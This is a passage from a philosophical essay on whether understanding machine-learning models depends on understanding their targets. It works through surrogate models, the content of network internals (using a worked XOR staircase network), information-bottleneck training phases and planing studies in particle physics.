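This is awkward for the dependence claim, because the computer scientist looks most closely at the internals and may know least about cancer. Checking a model's reliability does mean checking it against facts about cancer, as a defender could answer, but the computer scientist doesn't need to know those facts personally and can use test cases that pathologists have already diagnosed. AlphaFold's blind test relied on other people's laboratory work in the same way.

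People who work on learning systems routinely defer to experts on what those systems learn about. This can produce a reliable system, but it's less clear that they can come to understand the system this way. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, quotes an example from de Regt about a student who says that global warming happens because carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is increasing. The student is right about the cause, but she doesn't understand why the warming occurs unless she also has a theory or model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. By the same reasoning, someone who learns from a reliable source that a cash register should add doesn't yet understand why it should.

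Not all deference is like this. Suppose an engineer from a society without money asks a shopkeeper about purchases. The shopkeeper tells her that the order of the goods doesn't matter, that separate piles cost the same in total, that refunds cancel purchases, and that a second item adds its full price. She takes all this on trust, but works out for herself why the register adds. When the shopkeeper mentions a three-for-two offer, she realises that the register will overcharge. Hills's account requires her to handle neighbouring cases like this one, and someone who had taken only the conclusion on trust would have missed the problem.

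A user can therefore defer to an expert about what the target is like, but has to understand for themselves how those facts bear on the system. This is consistent with the dependence claim, because the engineer understands something about purchases by the end of the conversation. But the claim may require very little understanding of the target, since she doesn't need to know any economics or why a tin costs what it does.

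A biologist and a computer scientist who each know half of an explanation may be able to work as a team to repair and improve a system that neither could handle alone. Whether the team understands the system depends partly on what one means by "understand". The dependence claim, as defined, is about what a person understands, and neither of them knows the whole explanation.

### Simple models of complicated ones

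In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez argues that people with no special training can understand an opaque system through a simple stand-in. If he is right, the dependence claim looks too demanding. A *surrogate model* is a model M that imitates a more complicated model f, so that M(x) ≈ f(x) for an input x. Some surrogates are black boxes themselves, but Páez focuses on ones simple enough for lay users, such as short lists of rules and small decision trees, which he calls toy surrogate models.

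One of Páez's examples is a random forest that Bastani and colleagues trained to sort patients into high and low risk of type 2 diabetes, using their medications, demographic details and diagnosis codes. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers extracted a single tree from the forest. This tree was less accurate than the forest, but people could use it to answer questions about which groups of patients were at risk, and they answered more of them correctly with the tree than with a list of rules.

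Jung and colleagues used data on 165,000 cases to produce a checklist for judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The checklist used only two features, the defendant's age and any previous failure to appear in court, but did as well as random forests that used 64. They also showed how to select such features without expertise in the domain, and their method was competitive with opaque models in 22 other areas. This suggests that people can make and follow the simple model without understanding why defendants abscond. The result leaves open whether the forests do anything similar to the checklist, because Jung and colleagues fitted the checklist to court data and not to the forests' outputs.

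For Páez, a person understands a model if they can use it, manipulate it and work out what it would do if things were different. A patient with a decision tree can do this by following other branches. Páez places this understanding at Marr's top level, since a surrogate like the tree contains no information about the original model's procedure or hardware. The dependence claim is strongest at that level, so it would be seriously weakened if lay users could understand the model in this way without understanding the target.

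Some critics think that surrogates provide rationalisations instead of understanding, because they compute a different function from the original model and sometimes give different outputs. One defence is that idealised models in science have the same faults but still help people understand the systems they describe. The ideal gas law assumes that gas molecules don't interact, and a well-known model of food sharing among vampire bats assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. On this view, a surrogate is an idealised model of another model. It is simple enough to follow, shows which features hardly matter, and highlights the pattern that the user cares about.

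Páez also thinks that a false model can give understanding, but denies that surrogates are idealisations of the standard kinds. One reason is that many surrogates can fit the same model about equally well while using different features, whereas some idealised models are supposed to identify the real causes. For example, a patient could get different explanations of what drives the score from two trees that fit the model equally well. This seems a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a surrogate to show how the original works.

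There is also little evidence on whether surrogates work for their intended users. Páez reports a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which rules helped people identify the factor behind a system's advice, but not predict its advice in new situations. By Hills's standard, the ability to predict is more important.

Even when surrogates succeed, their users still rely on knowledge of the target. The diabetes tree is about cholesterol, tobacco, age and hypothyroidism, which are all things in the world. Páez says that toy surrogates work only when a system's features represent recognisable elements of the user's environment. He also says that understanding requires the user to be able to match the model's inputs, outputs and the function between them to real features and processes, "via folk or expert theories". Páez therefore comes close to conceding a modest version of the dependence claim.

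We can see how much knowledge of the target the vocabulary brings by taking the vocabulary away. If we replace "cholesterol" with x₁, "tobacco" with x₂ and "high risk" with 1, a person can still follow the branches, predict the output and say what it would have been if x₂ had been lower. As with the unlabelled tide program, this counts as some understanding. But a patient could do nothing with the tree, and nobody could tell whether it was sensible or absurd.

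Putting the words back adds some knowledge, though little of it is medical. Anyone who knows what the words mean knows that a person can smoke less tobacco but can't reduce their age. Such knowledge is sometimes enough to expose a mistake. Researchers used LIME, a method that approximates a model's behaviour around a single input with a simpler model, to examine a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. They found that it was relying on snow in the background, which anyone who knows what a wolf is can recognise as a mistake.

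In other cases, everyday knowledge isn't enough. Suppose one branch of the diabetes tree sends patients who take a weight-loss drug towards "high risk". A patient might conclude that stopping the drug would be safer. This could well improve the score, but the patient would probably be worse off, because the drug is a sign of the condition that raises the risk and not a cause of that risk. Seeing this requires knowing why doctors prescribe the drug, which the tree doesn't include. Páez accepts that surrogates don't supply causal information by themselves, and suggests in *Axe the X in XAI* that a surrogate need only be "causal enough", with the context determining how much causal knowledge it should display.

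The vocabulary is also harder to understand for some targets than for others. Nearly everyone can read a tree about age and tobacco. A surrogate for AlphaFold, if one could be built, would presumably be about charges, helices and contacts between amino acids, so its readers would need to know a fair amount of protein chemistry. Many systems use features that people can't interpret at all, and Páez acknowledges that nobody can extract a toy surrogate from these systems.

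## Whether a system's internals are about its target

The third premise of the argument from function is that understanding how a learning system does its job requires grasping what the system has learned and why that is right about the target. This assumes that something in the system is about the target. The assumption is easy to accept for the outputs, because people read them as tides or protein shapes, but less obvious for the weights and activations that produce them. If these are only numbers, an engineer who has never thought about the target may be able to explain them fully.

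Part of the confusion comes from the word "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers use it both for something inside a network, such as a direction among its activations, and for something in the world, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the inner item a vehicle and what it stands for its content. The dispute is over whether activations have content and, if they do, where it comes from.

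### A network for a staircase light

Boge argued in 2022 that weights and activations have no content, and he used a network small enough to check by hand. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, feed two hidden units, which feed one output:

h = max(Wx + b, 0),  y = w·h + c

Here W holds four weights, b two offsets, w two weights and c one offset, nine numbers in all. "Max" replaces any negative value with 0. With suitable numbers, y is the "exclusive or" of the inputs, meaning it is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

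Boge notes that the inputs could stand for two propositions or for two diodes in a circuit. They could also stand for the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase, wired so that the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Each time, the meaning of y changes too. But Boge holds that the nine numbers and the hidden units have no meaning that could change. They are just what the training program adjusts until the outputs are correct. He contrasts this with the equation for a damped oscillation. If its main variable is the position of a weight on a spring, another symbol stands for friction. If the main variable becomes the concentration of a chemical, that other symbol has to stand for something else.

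We can test this by writing out two networks that both compute "exclusive or":

Network A: h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0), y = h₁ − 2h₂

Network B: h₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), h₂ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0), y = h₁ + h₂

| x₁, x₂ | h₁, h₂ in A | h₁, h₂ in B | y in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network A counts the 1s and cancels the count when it reaches two. Network B has one unit for each way the inputs can differ. The −2 in network A doesn't correspond to anything on a staircase, so Boge seems right about single weights. The hidden units are harder for him to account for. In network A, h₂ is active exactly when both switches are up. If the inputs are connected to diodes instead, h₂ is active exactly when both diodes carry current. So what h₂ corresponds to changes with the interpretation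 of the inputs, much as it does for the friction symbol.

Boge accepts that people can associate units in image networks with edges or colours. But he regards a model as a tool that conscious agents use, and doubts that networks are such agents. On his view, there is no model inside a network until a scientist constructs one by interpreting the network, and talk of one before then is a metaphor. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "model". In network A, h₂ responds to the two switches whether or not anyone interprets the network. Boge can accept this, but he denies that responding is enough to make h₂ a model of anything.

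### A key that turns model facts into claims

In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan can grant Boge's point that low-level internals may stand for nothing and still hold that the model as a whole represents its target. She compares machine-learning models with toy models, which scientists simplify so drastically that they hardly resemble anything real. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, counters of two colours move around a checkerboard under a simple rule that favours neighbours of the same colour, and the board ends up segregated. No city works this way, because moving house costs money and institutions discriminate. Yet many philosophers think we can learn something about cities from the model.

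To explain how, Sullivan adopts the philosopher James Nguyen's view that a model represents a target when some key translates facts about the model into true claims about the target. A photograph of Barack Obama with its colours inverted looks less like him than an ordinary one, but anyone who knows the inversion rule can learn just as much from it. The key for Schelling's board translates "these counters will end up segregated" into the weaker claim that a city whose residents have such preferences is susceptible to segregation.

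Sullivan's main example from machine learning is a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. The photographs are shrunk to 299 × 299 pixels, and the network receives them as arrays of numbers. Connecting the network to melanoma takes two steps. First, an interpretability method turns the network's weights into a list of features that mattered to the classification. Then a key turns that list into a claim about skin, such as that certain differences in pigmentation may indicate melanoma. Sullivan allows that the right key for a given network may be unknown.

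This perhaps makes representation too easy to achieve. A sufficiently elaborate key could produce truths about moles from a railway timetable, because the key itself would contain those truths. The colour-swapping rule is harmless because it contains no information about Obama. Someone has to know about skin to tell whether a key for the skin network is equally harmless and whether the claims it yields are true. So Sullivan's view preserves the idea that networks represent their targets, but anyone who wants to say *what* a network represents must rely heavily on phenomenon understanding.

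For readers who reject Nguyen's view, Sullivan suggests asking where a model's idealisations fail. She says, for example, that a fully connected network's design treats the input variables as causally independent, which is an idealisation if the inputs are symptoms that influence one another. The example is debatable, since the staircase network is fully connected and its output depends on the two inputs in combination. But the general point is sound, and it supports the dependence claim, because the same design can be an idealisation for one disease and accurate for another whose symptoms are independent, and we can't find out which by inspecting the network.

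### Explanations to be extracted

Boge finds no model at all inside a network, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain explanations. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain networks by the causal mechanisms inside them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reason that regularities in the world carry over into training data, and that a network that does well on new data has picked up some of them, forming internal structure in the process. They conclude that the steps a network takes from an input to an output are an implicit explanation of that output, which researchers can try to extract.

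An extracted explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. Matching the outputs isn't enough, because someone who says that network B counts the switches that are up will predict the light correctly every time and still be wrong about how the network works. Knowing more about staircases wouldn't help, since networks A and B would work equally well on a staircase.

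These are explanations of the network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the subject a network is applied to as secondary, and their definition of mechanistic interpretability excludes explanations by purpose, such as that the heart is there to pump blood. By that standard, a researcher could explain network A faithfully using only arithmetic. This goes against the argument's second premise, which ties understanding how a thing works to its function.

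However, they also say that networks compute with representations, which makes content relevant again. They take their criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property Z if a probe could read Z from it, the network uses that information, and changing the pattern can make the network mistake an input for one that has Z. For example, let Z be "both switches are up", and suppose the staircase light comes on whenever y is above 0.5. In network A, h₂ is 1 exactly when both switches are up. Forcing h₂ to 0 while both are up makes y equal 2, so the light wrongly comes on. Forcing h₂ to 1 while only one is up makes y equal −1, so the light goes out, as it would if both were up. By these criteria, a hidden unit of the kind that Boge considers empty does represent something.

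But the researcher had to supply Z. With diodes attached, h₂ passes the test equally well as a representation of "both diodes carry current", and a researcher who didn't know about the diodes would report that it represents "both inputs are 1". No intervention inside the network can decide between these descriptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi move quickly from features of the input data to features of the external world, but the two can differ. For example, when the tide gauge's clock ran slow, the program's period of 12.30 hours matched the record but not the sea.

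### Including the connection to the world

One way to settle what a system's internal numbers are about is to count the wiring that connects them to the target as part of the system. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) takes this approach. It sets out conditions for a system to understand its target, rather than for a person to understand the system, some of which concern whether the system's internals are about the target. The system must contain a model that is adequate for its purpose and tracks some property of the target without memorising it. Stable bridge principles must connect the model to the target, and the system must be able to use the model to make predictions about the property.

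Bridge principles include the sensors and preprocessing that turn the world into inputs, and the rules that turn outputs into claims. Freeborn counts them as part of the system only if they operate automatically and are already in place when people start using the system. A probe that a researcher trains later can provide evidence about the system but isn't part of it. On this account, network A is about switches when someone has wired it to the switches and the light, but the same nine numbers would not be about switches if they were just stored in a file.

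To distinguish tracking from memorising, Freeborn uses compression. A hypothesis H compresses data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, L(D | H) is the number needed to fill in the data once the hypothesis is given, and L(D) is the number needed to list the data outright. The tide program does well by this measure, because seven numbers replace most of the information in 8,760 hourly readings. The staircase network does badly. Its nine numbers take up more room than a table of the four possible cases, so it hasn't found a regularity that a table would miss, even though h₂ passes Harding's test. Harding's criteria show what a unit does in a network, which is compatible with the network being no better than a table.

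Compression isn't sufficient either, because a network can compress its training data by relying on an accident of the sample. Freeborn therefore adds a robustness test, in which the predictions should stay about the same when the tester changes things that don't matter to the property, such as the lighting in a photograph. Which things don't matter depends on the property and on the tester's interests. The classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow behind them fails this test only if the tester thinks to remove the snow and considers it irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf. So a person needs some phenomenon understanding to establish that a system models its target.

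Understanding the phenomenon may still not help much in deciphering the model. Freeborn expects that deep networks often represent things in ways that don't match the target's natural variables, and that their competence is spread over many fragments, each reliable only locally. If Freeborn is right, an expert on the target may find few familiar quantities inside the network.

### The same device in another world

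Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, gives an argument that, if correct, shows that the target is not part of the mechanism at all. The argument is about brains, but it applies to any device that computes. Marr's theory of vision includes a filter that takes in the light intensity at each point of an image, smooths it, and calculates how it changes across the image. Egan observes that the filter would compute the same mathematical function in a world where light behaved differently, or as part of an auditory system. Similarly, in one theory of how people reach for objects, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the object's. A sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure lie relative to his home port could do the same subtraction to find his course.

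Egan identifies the device by its mathematical function. Saying that its states represent edges or hands is a gloss, an informal description that connects the mathematics to the ability people wanted to explain. She imagines a visual mechanism, Visua, whose states correlate with the edges of objects. On another planet, the states of a physically identical mechanism correlate with shadows, because light behaves differently there, and tracking shadows helps the local creatures see. In a new edition of a textbook for both planets, the writer says that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. The new term makes the book harder to use but doesn't change the mechanism.

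Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, objects that which mathematical function a system computes can depend on what its signals stand for. Suppose a robot's arm is controlled by an electrical gate whose output is high when at least one of its two inputs is high. If a high signal means pressure on one side of the gripping surface, the gate computes "or", since its output indicates pressure on the left or the right. If a *low* signal means pressure, the same gate computes "and", since its output is low only when both inputs are. Each description explains the arm's movement in only one of these set-ups, so Shagrir concludes that something outside the gate must determine which function it computes.

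This is a serious problem for brains, where nobody has specified which voltages count as which numbers. It is smaller for artificial networks, because the computer's conventions settle that the staircase network gives 0 for two 1s. They don't settle whether 1 means "true". If 0 meant "true" throughout, the network would no longer compute "exclusive or", because its output would be true when its inputs were the same. An engineer can still explain every number the network produces without deciding which number means "true", which is all Egan's view requires here.

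So if Egan is right, network A's mechanism contains nothing about staircases for the engineer to miss. Along with the mathematics, though, Egan's theory still includes general facts about the device's normal surroundings, such as that sharp changes in intensity that coincide at several scales probably mark a physical boundary. These facts are needed to explain why computing this function helps an animal see. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, Egan calls them the ecological component and says they explain this success without any appeal to content.

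A reader of the summary objected that nobody can choose the relevant facts without first interpreting the internal states. For example, a state in a frog's visual system correlates with flies, with frog food and with small dark moving things, and the theorist must decide which correlation belongs in the theory. Egan replied that the theorist starts from the ability to be explained, looks for what in the environment correlates with its successful use, and chooses according to the purpose of the explanation. This answers the objection, but it requires the theorist to know what the ability is and a good deal about flies and ponds. The claim that understanding a system requires understanding its target is therefore still supported for explaining the system's success, but not for describing its mechanism.

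### Content that comes from training

Other philosophers think that a system's history gives its states their content. As Freeborn summarises accounts such as Millikan's, an inner state that correlates with the world becomes a representation only through its proper function, the role for which selection or training shaped it. That role determines what counts as correct. Shea proposes that representations are internal states that help a system perform a task by standing in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and interacting in internal processes. Natural selection and learning tend to produce such arrangements because both are stabilising processes.

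These accounts suit learning systems because training keeps whatever helps with the task. Suppose one copy of network A learned from staircase data and another from circuit data, and they ended up with identical weights. In the first, h₂ exists because it helped the network give the right answer about the light when both switches were up, so h₂ is about both switches being up. In the second, h₂ is about diodes. A network that acquired the same weights by accident has no content, just as Millikan's accidental double has a heart without a function. On this view the third premise is true of the internals, because someone who knows only the arithmetic lacks a fact about h₂, namely what it is for.

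It is hard to say exactly which fact. Suppose a unit in the wolf classifier becomes active when there is snow in the picture, and training kept the unit because most of the wolves in the photographs stood in snow. Does it represent snow or wolves? If it represents wolves, it is wrong when it responds to a husky in the snow, but if it represents snow, it is correct and the error comes later, where the network passes from snow to "wolf". The unit's history includes both the correlation with snow and the reward for saying "wolf", so it isn't obvious that history alone can decide. Egan thinks that no natural relation ever singles out one content, and that we settle on one for convenience. She could describe the case completely by saying that the unit responds to snow and that snow went along with wolves in the training photographs. An engineer who wants to repair the classifier needs both of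 those facts, and it's hard to see what deciding the unit's true content would add.

### Dependence at the edges

Denying that the internals have content removes one reason for believing the dependence claim, but it does not refute the claim. If h₂ has no content, an engineer who explains network A in pure arithmetic has left nothing out of her account of the internals. But the third premise does not require content inside the network. What the system has learned can simply be the mapping from inputs to outputs, and someone who wants to know why that mapping is right still has to know what the inputs and outputs stand for. Boge himself insists that the interpretation of a network comes entirely from how people conceptualise its inputs and outputs, which they must do before training.

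The amount of phenomenon understanding this takes varies widely. For the staircase light, a person must be able to recognise a switch. For AlphaFold, they must know that the letters stand for amino acids and the numbers for positions of atoms, which is far less than knowing why proteins fold. Boge's main example, from particle physics, takes much more. Physicists at CERN train networks to sort collisions into "signal", which looks like the decay of a particle they are searching for, and "background". They turn the detector's electronic readings into tracks, and the tracks into types of particle, momenta and even missing energy, which is energy they expect but don't detect. A person who doesn't know a fair amount of physics can't say what the network's inputs are, let alone what it means for a collision to count as signal. In this case, the dependence on phenomenon understanding has moved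 to the network's inputs and outputs but is no weaker.

A fault in the wiring shows that it then matters little whether h₂ has content. Suppose the sensor on the bottom switch sticks, so that x₂ is always 1. When the top switch is up and the bottom one is down, h₂ is active and the light stays off, though it should be on. A follower of Millikan will say that h₂ misrepresents the switches. Egan will say that the network still computes the same function, but that in these surroundings doing so no longer works the light correctly. Boge will say that the inputs no longer mean what people took them to mean. The engineer who knows only the arithmetic sees two 1s go in and a 0 come out, as they should in network A, so on all three views she can't find the fault until someone tells her about the switches.

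## How a system learns and what it has learned

The engineer with the stuck switch was dealing with a trained network. One can also try to understand the training. If someone can explain how a network learns without knowing anything about what it learns, then at least this part of model understanding doesn't depend on phenomenon understanding.

Boge's distinction between how-opacity and what-opacity is the most developed version of this idea. Both concern training. How-opacity is ignorance of how training changes the network, and what-opacity is ignorance of what in the data drives those changes. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, had already distinguished the opacity that comes from the method of deep learning from the question of what scientists learn from the resulting model. Boge now argues that what-opacity doesn't reduce to how-opacity.

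For this, Boge needs a test of whether two features of a process's opacity are independent. He counts them as independent if people can address them using disjoint sets of variables that refer to distinct features of the process. Some variables describe the method, such as the weights or the activation function (the rule by which a unit turns its input into an output). Others describe the task, such as the mass of a particle or the parts of a protein. Boge compares the total opacity of a process to a function of two quantities, where one can hold either quantity fixed while varying the other. He needs only one study of each kind to make his point, and he takes the first from information theory and the second from particle physics.

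### Two phases of training

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treated each layer of a network as a single random variable T. During training they tracked how much T reveals about the input X and how much it reveals about the correct label Y. Their measure was mutual information, which for the input is

I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [ p(x,t) / (p(x)p(t)) ]

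The sum runs over all pairs of an input x and a layer state t. It is zero if knowing the layer's state gives you no information about the input, and it goes up by one bit for each evenly balanced yes-or-no question about the input that you can answer from that state.

The inputs were strings of twelve 0s and 1s, representing twelve points spread evenly over a sphere. There are 4,096 such strings. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby labeled each string 0 or 1 using a slightly random rule that did not depend on how the sphere was rotated. The strings fall into 64 groups, each made up of strings that can be rotated into one another. A layer that represents only the group therefore keeps all the input's information about the label, although it carries at most 6 of the input's 12 bits.

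Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting weights. For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. For most of the remaining passes, which numbered up to 10,000, the layers slowly lost information about the input. They called this second phase compression and attributed it to noise. Once the error is small, the average change that training makes to a weight is tiny compared with the random variation from batch to batch. The weights then drift randomly, within the limits that keep the error small, and this erases details of the input that the label doesn't need. The two phases also appeared with a quite different rule for assigning labels.

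Boge points out that the nature of the inputs and labels did not matter for observing the two phases. The strings could have stood for almost anything, and the information in the layers was what changed during the study.

The result itself is in doubt. In 2019 Saxe and colleagues repeated the analysis with other kinds of network. The 2020 review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* reports that compression appears in networks whose units use the tanh function, as Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's did, but not in networks of ReLU units (the "max" units of the staircase network). The ReLU networks still did well on new data, according to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025). The review also describes a network that compressed but did badly on new data, so compression can't be a simple cause of successful learning.

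The choice of activation function could affect the measured information. Tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted the results into 30 equal bins before they calculated the information. Suppose two inputs give a unit the values 1 and 1.5. Tanh turns these into 0.76 and 0.91, which fall into different bins. If training then doubles the weights, the values become 2 and 3, and the outputs become 0.96 and 0.995, both in the top bin, which starts at 0.93. The measured information drops, although the unit still gives two different outputs. A ReLU unit would output 2 and 3. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* likewise holds that the compression in tanh networks was not genuine, and attributes it to injected randomness.

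Other papers describe the challenge as milder. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) describes Saxe and colleagues as rejecting only the idea that every network ends training with a separate compression phase. According to *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023), they found that fitting and compression happen in parallel. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) calls the results on compression inconsistent and mentions a study in which networks with more compression in the final layer were also more accurate on new data.

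Boge mentions that the result depends on the activation function and says that this doesn't affect his argument. He is right on that narrow point, and the dispute even helps him, because the two sides disagreed about activation functions and ways of measuring information without having to ask what the points on the sphere stood for. But on Beisbart's account an explanation has to be correct to give understanding, so this is a poor example of someone who has *understood* how a network learns, though it does illustrate that one can ask a question about learning without mentioning a target.

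Leaving the target out also has a drawback, which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge. If the labels follow strictly from the inputs, shuffling the inputs doesn't change the mutual information. Mutual information alone therefore can't distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random assignment of labels. They addressed this by softening the rule so that labels became less certain near the boundary between 0 and 1. A measure that doesn't account for what the network is learning will miss some of what makes learning easy or hard.

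Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also knew their target. They had written the rule themselves, and it was just a table of 4,096 probabilities, so they could calculate a layer's information about the label directly. They also needed this knowledge to interpret one of their findings. When they trained networks on 85% of the strings, the second phase mostly increased the layers' information about the label. When they trained on 5%, it reduced that information considerably. The same process discarded useless detail in the first case and useful detail in the second, and telling the two apart requires knowing what bears on the label.

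### Taking one variable away at a time

Boge's other example comes from the search for new particles, where networks sort collisions into signal and background. In 2014, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson used simulated collisions to test how well networks could do this. Boge and Grünke describe the study's main comparison, which was between a network with five hidden layers and one with a single hidden layer.

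Some of the inputs were low-level quantities, close to what a detector records, such as a particle's momentum at right angles to the beam. Others were high-level quantities that physicists calculate from these, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. Boge reports that the deep network outperformed the shallow networks and boosted decision trees, another standard method, when all of them had only the low-level quantities. Adding the high-level quantities improved the other methods greatly but the deep network only modestly. Baldi and colleagues concluded that the deep network was learning the information in the high-level quantities from the low-level ones alone.

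That conclusion leaves open which quantities mattered. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, tried to find out in a simpler case. They simulated collisions that produce an electron and a positron, either through an ordinary photon or through a hypothetical heavy particle, the Z′. A network had to tell the Z′ collisions from the photon ones using the energies E and momenta p of the electron and positron. The best clue is a quantity called the invariant mass, m:

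m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

In units where the speed of light is 1, the values of m cluster around the Z′ particle's mass in the Z′ collisions and fall off smoothly in the photon collisions.

Chang and colleagues removed this clue with a technique they call planing. They weighted each collision by the inverse of how common its value of m was, which made all values of m about equally common in both sets. They then trained new networks on the weighted data and scored each network by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen Z′ collision above a randomly chosen photon collision. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

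| Training data | No hidden layer | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Energies and momenta | 0.746 | 0.989 |
| The same, with m added | 0.939 | 0.989 |
| Energies and momenta, with m planed away | 0.506 | 0.494 |

The simple network does much better when it has m as an input, but it still does worse than the deep one. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that the simple network can apply a cut-off on only one side, whereas the Z′ collisions form a peak with photon collisions on both sides of it. They knew from theory that mass was the only thing to find for this version of the Z′, and planing confirmed it, since both networks could only guess without m. Someone who saw only the scores might suspect that the deep network had found something else.

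In a second version, the Z′ interacts only with left-handed particles. The simple network still scored 0.627 after planing for mass. Chang and colleagues found in the planed data that the electron usually had a larger rapidity (a measure of how fast a particle moves along the beam) than the positron. When they planed for both the mass and this difference, the simple network scored 0.524 and the deep one 0.532. They couldn't say whether the small remainder was physics or noise from binning the data.

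Boge notes that getting these results did not require knowing how the networks changed during training. The variables that Chang and colleagues removed describe collisions, not the networks' weights or layers.

However, the study shows less than its title suggests, because every score after planing comes from a new network. Chang and colleagues directly measured how much a good network could learn from the data once a clue had been removed. To conclude that the *first* network had relied on mass, they assume that a sufficiently deep and well-trained network uses all the available information. That is plausible for a network that scores 0.989. But planing would give the same result for any two networks that did equally well, however differently they worked inside, so it couldn't distinguish network A from network B on the staircase.

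Planing itself requires no physics. Chang and colleagues first tried it on a made-up set of points, where the signal was concentrated inside a cylinder and towards its top. Planing for the distance from the axis and the height reduced the scores to about 0.5. But someone has to think of the variable to remove, and for the collisions this took physicists. Chang and colleagues write that the procedure can be systematic but is most efficient when combined with physical intuition. They also describe a network that separated points inside a circle from points outside it. Its boundary was roughly circular because the data were, but the network could not discover that the shape was a circle, so a person has to supply that concept in order to say that the network had learned a circle.

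So the dependence claim applies differently to Boge's two cases. One can study how a network learns without knowing what its inputs stand for, but finding out what it has learned, and putting this in terms that explain anything, took a good deal of phenomenon understanding.

### What separate variables can't separate

The two studies Boge uses meet his criterion fairly well, but both vary the number of layers. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby do this to see what depth contributes, and Chang and colleagues do it to see whether the information left after planing was linear. Boge could answer that the main findings hold without these comparisons.

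A bigger problem is that the criterion shows only that people can investigate the two questions separately, not that a *full* answer to one can leave out the other. With the tide program, one person could study how quickly the error shrinks as the program adjusts its seven numbers, without looking at which numbers it is approaching. Another could remove the 12-hour wave from the record, fit the program again and see how much worse it gets. They would use different variables, but a full explanation of why the slow clock gave the program the wrong periods would have to mention both the fitting procedure and the clock's effect on the record.

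Boge grants that many studies address both kinds of opacity at once, and that reducing how-opacity first sometimes helps to find out what a network has learned. In one of his examples, Senior and colleagues trained a network to predict distances between the amino acids in a protein, and asked how it arrived at its predictions. They answered by working out which parts of the input affected the output most. For two amino acids in direct contact, the most influential pairs lay within or between the local structures (such as helices) that the two belonged to. Boge warns readers not to be misled by the word "how", because the answer concerns what the network had picked up. But the researchers asked how the network worked and got an answer about protein structure, which is some evidence that "how it works" includes more than training.

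Neither of Boge's two studies explains how a finished network gets from a particular input to its output. Someone could know that training goes through two phases and that the network relies on invariant mass without knowing which units, if any, calculate the mass. Søgaard's 2023 distinction between two kinds of opacity applies here. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if they can't say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data. Søgaard compares these to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour or by saying that the symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

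According to Søgaard, a decision tree with a million branches is inference-opaque, because nobody can keep that many conditions in mind. It isn't training-opaque, because each number in it is a statistic that is easy to calculate from the data. So these two kinds of opacity can also occur separately. But even Søgaard's definition of training-opacity refers to the data. This matters for the doctor's second justification, because the doctor has to know which similarities between patients count. If all the earlier cancer patients had also come in on a Tuesday, an account of the training data that gave this similarity as much weight as the symptoms would explain very little.

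### Why training is hard to understand even with full access

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, try to explain why training is opaque even to the people who run it. They define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of how the weights change over time and of what this leads to, such as how quickly training settles down. The designers of a network can have the code, the data, the settings and every intermediate weight, but they usually can't predict, even roughly, what training will do before they run it. The ability to make such rough predictions is close to de Regt's standard for an intelligible theory.

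Stein and Raidl compare training with complex systems in nature and find three properties that the two share. One is sensitivity to the starting point. They illustrate it with a formula from population biology, x → 4x(1 − x), which one applies over and over. Ten steps from 0.51 lead to 0.530, and ten steps from 0.52 lead to 0.996. In networks, what matters is the distribution from which designers draw the random starting weights. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl report, a network learned successfully with one setting of this distribution and not at all with another. In a different experiment, the choice made a difference of up to 12% in the error on new data. (They concede that it is debatable whether these count as small changes.)

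The second property is feedback. The slope of the loss with respect to one weight depends on all the other weights, which are changing too. Stein and Raidl suggest this may be why researchers have no manageable theory of how the individual weights of realistic networks evolve. Researchers rely on experiments instead, and some results don't replicate.

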